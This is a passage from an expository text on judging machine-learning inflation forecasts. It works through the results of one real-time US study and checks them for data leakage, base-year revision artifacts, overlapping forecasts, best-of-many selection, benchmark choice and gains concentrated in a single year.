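No model in the comparison forecast both the rise and the fall in inflation well. The autoregression came closest, with an RMSE of 2.5 points in the rise and 1.7 in the fall. Deep-π* was slightly better in the rise and worse in the fall. An RMSE of about two points is still large relative to the Federal Reserve's 2% target. A central bank that relied on any of these models would have responded late to the rise, the fall, or both.

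To forecast the rise in inflation, a model had to move quickly away from the average of the previous thirty years, and to forecast the fall it had to move quickly back. A model that responds faster to recent inflation also takes longer to forecast the end of a surge. Getting both right requires information that isn't in past inflation, such as how long a supply disruption will last. Labour-market data improved Deep-π*'s forecasts in 2021 but made them worse a year later.

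Another approach is to keep several models and change the weight on each as conditions change. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Gao, Hazell and colleagues (2026) tried this on UK data. They used boosted trees to forecast inflation from the whole distribution of individual price changes, since the number and size of the changes may show a shift that the average hides. The trees beat a univariate benchmark only after 2020. They then combined the forecasts with an algorithm that uses the trees only when they have been performing well. The algorithm is based on a test that can detect periods when one forecast was better than another without specifying their start or length in advance. The combination was about as accurate as the benchmark before 2020 and more accurate at every horizon afterwards.

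Comparing the models' past forecasts protects a forecaster against using a flexible model in calm years, when it adds little, but this works more slowly at long horizons. A forecaster who began comparing year-ahead forecasts in January 2021 would have had the first result in January 2022, when twelve-month inflation was already 7.5%.

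## When can a forecasting gain be trusted?

Few studies of machine learning and inflation include a Phillips curve, and most use revised data. Agyekum and Obese avoided both problems in a study from August 2026. They forecast the twelve-month CPI rate with eight models, all using data as first published. The models include the twelve-month random walk, an autoregression with one lag, a Phillips curve, and support vector regression, which forecasts from similar past months, like kernel ridge regression.

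The random walk, the autoregression and the Phillips curve use only inflation and unemployment. The other five models use nine predictors: inflation in the current month and the two before it, the unemployment rate, the unemployment gap, payroll growth, GDP growth, PCE inflation, and the difference between ten-year and two-year Treasury yields. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points for 204 to 208 forecasts, which begin in February 2007 according to the paper.

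| Model | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 |
| Autoregression | 0.83 | 1.38 | 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Linear regression, nine predictors | 0.97 | 1.73 | 2.17 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Support vector regression | 1.12 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 |

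Three months ahead, the random walk was more accurate than the Phillips curve, which beat all four machine-learning models. At longer horizons, boosting was far more accurate than any other model, with an RMSE 35% lower than the Phillips curve's at six months and 33% lower at twelve.

Agyekum and Obese ran twelve Diebold–Mariano tests, comparing each machine-learning model with the Phillips curve at each horizon. Only boosting at six months was significant at the 10% level, with a p-value of 0.097. At twelve months, boosting's p-value was 0.22.

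The most direct test available shows a very large gain for one model, but the gain is not statistically significant. Before interpreting it, we should check whether a mistake in the design could have produced it.

### Outcomes from the future

A forecasting model learns from pairs. Each pair joins the predictors in one month to inflation some months later. Suppose a forecaster in December 2020 wants to forecast inflation twelve months ahead. These are some of the pairs in a data set that someone assembles today:

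| Predictors from | Inflation a year later | Available for a forecast made in December 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 1.2% in November 2020 | Yes |
| December 2019 | 1.4% in December 2020 | Yes, and it is the last one |
| January 2020 | 1.4% in January 2021 | No |
| November 2020 | 6.8% in November 2021 | No |

(Strictly, the forecaster has to wait until the middle of January 2021, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the CPI for December.)

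It is easy to write a program that trains on every row dated before December 2020, including eleven pairs with outcomes in 2021. Economic conditions in December 2020 were almost the same as in November, so a tree model would put the two months in the same leaf and forecast something near 7%. That would be close to the actual December 2021 inflation rate of 7.0%, but nobody could have made the forecast in December 2020, because the 2021 outcomes were not yet known.

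Agyekum and Obese write that they refitted each model "using only the training observations available up to that point". They don't say whether they dropped the pairs with later outcomes or only the rows with later predictors, so what follows is inferred from their results.

Leakage would produce three features seen in the results. One is that boosting shows no gain at the three-month horizon but large gains at six and twelve months. A program with this mistake would include two leaked pairs at three months, five at six and eleven at twelve.

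Another is how slowly boosting's error grows with the forecast horizon. Between three and six months, it grew by 4%, while the random walk's grew by 60% and the Phillips curve's by 67%. If monthly surprises were independent, the error would grow by 41%, because the number of unknown monthly changes doubles and the error grows with the square root of that number.

The twelve-month error is also suspiciously small. An RMSE of 1.30 over 204 forecasts means the squared errors add up to about 347. Inflation averaged 6.2% between April 2021 and March 2022. If a model had forecast 2.5% for each of those months, roughly what professional forecasters expected, those twelve forecasts alone would have contributed 185 to the total. That leaves 162 for the other 192 forecasts, which include the peak in mid-2022 and the rapid fall in 2023. It is hard to stay within that total without forecasting part of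 the surge a year ahead. But the trees had no example of such a surge to learn from, because the data began in 2000 and contained no twelve-month rate above about 5.6% until 2021.

The random forest's result is evidence against leakage, because the forest learned from the same pairs but was only 2% more accurate than the Phillips curve at twelve months. Agyekum and Obese required at least five months in each of the forest's leaves, which would weaken the effect of a few leaked pairs, but eleven should still have improved its accuracy noticeably. I think leakage is plausible but not proven.

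Agyekum and Obese offer their program as supplementary material, so readers can test whether the gain is real. They can delete the last eleven training pairs before each twelve-month fit, or the last five before each six-month fit, and rerun the comparison. If boosting's RMSE rises to about 1.9, the gain was not real.

### Data as first published

Leakage can also come through the predictors if a model is trained on revised figures. Real-time tests prevent this by using vintages, the figures available at the time of each forecast. Agyekum and Obese took their vintages from ALFRED, an archive at the St. Louis Fed that records every published value of a series and its release date.

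Data revisions are less of a problem for the CPI than for the PCE price index. *How Large Are Inflation Revisions?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2023) explains that only the CPI's seasonal adjustment changes after publication, so the twelve-month rate is essentially final when first published. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises the PCE price index repeatedly. By July 2021, it had changed its core figure for September 2018 five times.

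Some of those changes are large enough to matter. For March 2009, during the financial crisis, BEA first put twelve-month core PCE inflation at 1.8%. The current figure is 0.8%. A model fitted to current data would therefore start from a sharp fall in inflation that forecasters at the time couldn't see. BEA also revises inflation upwards. In September 2023, it raised its figure for PCE inflation at the end of 2022 from 3.7% to 4.1% (BNN Bloomberg, 2023).

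Croushore (2019), in *Revisions to PCE Inflation Measures*, found that forecasters can predict part of the change between the first release of PCE inflation and the annual revision in the following year. A forecaster could therefore correct the first figures before using them, and a real-time test that skips this step slightly understates how accurate the forecasts could have been.

Even so, these revisions are modest. The New York Fed economists compared the first and latest figures for twelve-month core PCE inflation in 2001–2018. The difference ranged from −1 to 1.6 points and was within half a point 90% of the time. Agyekum and Obese report much larger revisions to the overall PCE index, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points and a maximum of 11.1 points. The overall index includes food and energy, which core excludes, but that can't explain a gap that wide.

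A change of base year can. The PCE index measures prices relative to a base year, in which it averages 100, and BEA moves the base year forward every few years. In BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays* (2009) for March of that year, the index for December 2008 is 120.665, with 2000 as the base year. That summer BEA moved the base year to 2005. In BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays* (2010), the index for December 2009 is 110.401. Anyone who divides the new figure by the old one gets

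100 × (110.401 / 120.665 − 1) = −8.5%

The same 2010 release gives the correct twelve-month rate, 2.1%. Comparing −8.5% with 2.1% produces a "revision" of 10.6 points, close to the largest one that Agyekum and Obese report. BEA (2023) noted that moving the base year from 2012 to 2017 does not affect percentage changes in the index. That holds as long as both index levels come from the same vintage.

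The average revision fits this explanation too. Genuine revisions should mostly cancel out, but the reported average is +1.4 points. BEA changed the base year five times between 2003 and 2023. Each change would make about twelve months of first-published rates too low by 6 to 11 points, or about 7.5 on average. Sixty such months out of roughly 300 would give an average revision of 1.5 points.

Changing the base year has the opposite effect on GDP. A later base year raises real GDP in dollars, so growth calculated across the change looks too fast and the revision is negative. The average reported GDP revision is −1.8 points, and the largest is 15.1. Agyekum and Obese attribute the largest to a benchmark update, and they use yearly growth rates to avoid jumps when the base year changes. But a growth rate avoids the jump only if the data for both months come from the same vintage, and I can't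 tell from the paper whether the program did this.

If first-published PCE inflation did not actually show falling prices in a fifth of all months, the paper's explanation for its low Shapley value fails. A series with that error would be a poor predictor for any model, whatever the quality of BEA's first estimates.

The mistake would explain why the linear regression on nine predictors had a higher twelve-month RMSE with first-published data (2.17) than with revised data (1.78). A linear equation multiplies a false −8.5% by a coefficient and adds the result to the forecast, while a tree only sorts that month into a different group. The mistake would not explain boosting's gain over the Phillips curve, because the curve uses neither PCE inflation nor GDP, and bad predictors could only have hurt boosting.

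Readers can check any real-time study against the size of the official data revisions. For example, the random forest's gain in the real-time test by Medeiros and colleagues is only as reliable as the data vintages it uses, and their odd result for twelve-month totals would be a good place to start checking.

### How many forecasts are there really?

Even with clean data, 204 forecasts are much less evidence than they seem, because neighbouring year-ahead forecasts share most of their surprises.

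Suppose every month brings an independent surprise. The errors of two twelve-month forecasts made k months apart then have a correlation of 1 − k/12, or 0.92 for neighbouring months and zero after a year. Adding up these correlations shows that the average of the errors has a variance twelve times as large as it would with independent errors. So the 204 forecasts contain about as much information as 204 / 12 = 17 independent ones, one for each separate year. (The squared errors are a little less correlated. The same sum for them gives about 25.)

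The real number may be smaller still. Agyekum and Obese report 204 to 208 forecasts in one place and "roughly 150 recursive steps" of refitting in another. They also required at least 60 months of data before the first forecast. If the 208 months include those 60, 148 are left for testing, which matches the second number. The forecasts would then begin in about 2012 instead of 2007, so the test would miss the 2008 recession and contain about twelve separate years.

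The Diebold–Mariano statistic is the average difference in squared errors divided by its standard error. Suppose the average difference is 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 5. If we treat 204 forecasts as independent, the standard error is 5 / √204 = 0.35 and the statistic is 2.9, which looks like strong evidence of a gain. If the variance of the average difference is actually twelve times as large, the standard error is 1.21 and the statistic is 0.8, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

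Agyekum and Obese correct for overlap by adding eleven estimated correlations to the variance at the twelve-month horizon. This is the standard method, but each correlation is estimated from about 17 years of data or less, so the total is very imprecise. Their formula also gives all eleven full weight, so the estimated variance can be close to zero or even negative. One of their comparisons, between two versions of support vector regression, produced a test statistic of 394,333, which they rightly set aside. Giving less weight to the more distant correlations prevents negative variances, but the sample is still short.

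Suppose one model's RMSE really is 10% lower than another's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because both miss the same shocks. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average test statistic reaches the 5% significance level after about 75 separate years. Nobody has that many years of comparable out-of-sample forecasts, so a single study of twelve-month US inflation can't confirm a 10% gain, however careful it is.

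Under the same assumptions, about twelve separate years are enough to detect a true gain of a third. Boosting's gain at twelve months was that large, but its p-value was still 0.22. One likely reason is that the gain came from a few extreme months, and a few big differences raise the standard error along with the average.

### The best of many models

Boosting is also the best of four machine-learning models, and choosing the best model after seeing the results inflates its measured gain. Suppose several models are exactly as accurate as the benchmark, but chance typically moves each measured RMSE up or down by 5%. The table shows the average apparent gain of the model that scores best.

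| Number of models tried | Gain of the best, unrelated errors | Gain of the best, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 5% | 2% |
| 21 | 9% | 4% |
| 100 | 13% | 6% |

The last column is more realistic, because models fitted to the same data make similar mistakes. Even there, the best of 100 useless models looks 6% better than the benchmark, and many gains in this literature are no larger than that.

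The same arithmetic applies to significance tests. Agyekum and Obese found one significant result in twelve tests at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce 1.2 on average, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 72%.

The number of models in the published table is only a lower limit on the number tried. Researchers also try different sets of predictors, sample periods and settings, and readers rarely learn how many. To check whether the winning model would also have won earlier, a reader can choose the best model on the first half of the forecasts and measure its gain on the second half only. The winner can change, as it did among Paranhos's neural networks.

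A forecasting gain needs no correction for picking the best of many models if the researcher named the main model in advance or reports the average gain of a whole class of models. Few abstracts mention these averages.

### The benchmark and the settings

The benchmark should be the best simple forecast at the horizon in question, which isn't always the one in the paper's title. Six months ahead, the random forest's RMSE was 9% lower than the Phillips curve's but only 1% lower than the random walk's, because the Phillips curve did badly at that horizon. A reader can usually check this by dividing the model's error by the lowest error among the simple models in the table.

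For US inflation, the simple models should include an autoregression, the twelve-month version of the random walk, UC-SV and a Phillips curve. Agyekum and Obese include all of these except UC-SV. They also have no model with a local mean and no survey forecast, which has been the hardest kind to beat outside the surge. Their gain of a third over the Phillips curve might well be smaller against a survey.

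Comparing the forest with a linear model that uses the same predictors shows how much of its gain comes from the extra predictors and how much from a more flexible equation. With revised data, the forest's twelve-month RMSE was 1.80, against 1.94 for the Phillips curve, 1.78 for a plain linear regression on nine predictors and 1.77 for the elastic net. The forest did not improve on the linear models, so its gain over the curve in that test came from the extra predictors.

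A model's settings, such as the number of trees, need the same scrutiny. If a researcher tries fifty combinations of settings and reports the one with the lowest error in the test period, the test period has become part of the fitting and the forecasts are no longer out-of-sample. The best-of-many table also applies here, with each combination counted as a model.

The safe methods are to fix the settings beforehand or to choose them on years that end before the first test forecast, as Paranhos did. Readers can check this by comparing the last month of data that influenced the settings with the first month of the test. If the paper doesn't give the former, it is safer to assume that the tuning data and the test period overlap. Agyekum and Obese kept one set of near-default settings for each model throughout, so boosting is unlikely to have won because it was tuned on the test data. Their approach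 probably handicaps some models, and support vector regression might have done better three months ahead with some tuning.

### One good year

A forecasting gain over twenty years can come from a single year. For example, two models might each make 204 monthly forecasts and be equally accurate in 192 of them, with a mean squared error of 1. In the other twelve months, at the height of an inflation surge, the benchmark misses by five points each month and the flexible model by three. The benchmark's RMSE is then 1.55 and the flexible model's is 1.21, a ratio of 0.78. A reader who sees only the ratio will think the flexible model is 22% better in general, although it was no better in sixteen of the seventeen years.

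A forecasting gain that comes from one inflation surge might still be useful, since good forecasts matter most during a surge. But it is one observation, and the results for 2021–2023 differed a lot between the rise and the fall in inflation. A forecaster needs evidence that the model would also improve forecasts in a surge with a different cause.

To check whether a forecasting gain is steady, readers can compare results by subperiod, including at least one calm period and more than one turbulent one. If the paper has no such table, a plot of the cumulative difference in squared errors serves the same purpose. A steady slope means the gain built up throughout the sample, while a single jump means it came from one episode. Agyekum and Obese plot rolling 24-month errors for the three-month horizon only, and the errors of all four models in that plot spike starting in 2021. They don't break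 down the six- and twelve-month errors by period, so the plot can't show when boosting's gain at those horizons occurred.

Comparing mean absolute errors is a quick alternative. In the example, the benchmark and the flexible model have the same typical error outside the surge, so the ratio of their mean absolute errors would be noticeably closer to one than 0.78 is.

### Longer horizons

Inflation over the next month or two depends mostly on petrol prices and the monthly changes already in the twelve-month rate, and simple models handle both reasonably well. Forecasting gains are more useful at horizons of a year or more, because central banks need to know about inflation that far ahead. Several of the studies in earlier sections found that flexible models gained more at those horizons.

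Leakage also grows with the horizon, so a gain that gets larger at longer horizons can come from either a good model or a faulty program. The error itself, rather than the ratio, can help tell them apart. It should rise with the horizon until it levels off at about the volatility of inflation, and it should almost never fall. In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, Agyekum (2026) found that a linear time-series model was the most accurate for Canadian inflation one month ahead and that boosted trees were by far the best at twelve months. But the trees' RMSE fell from 1.29 at six months to 0.94 at twelve, which is hard to explain without leakage or an easier set of test months.

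### Designs older than the test

Refitting a model every month with the right vintages and pairs does not remove the researcher's hindsight. Someone who designs a model in 2024 knows that vacancies turned out to be informative and that models with a fixed average did badly. The Hemisphere Neural Network and Deep-π* both have this weakness, and language models may also have memorised the outcomes.

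Readers can check a forecasting gain by counting only the forecasts for months after the design became public. Most papers have no such forecasts. The design in Agyekum and Obese dates from August 2026, so the first twelve-month forecast that can count is the one for August 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the inflation figure for that month in September 2027.

Replicating a published model on newer data is a quick way to test it on data that could not have influenced its design. Medeiros and colleagues published their random forest before the inflation surge, so nobody could have adjusted its design to fit the newer data that Naghi and colleagues used in their replication. In that replication, the random forest lost its lead over the other models.
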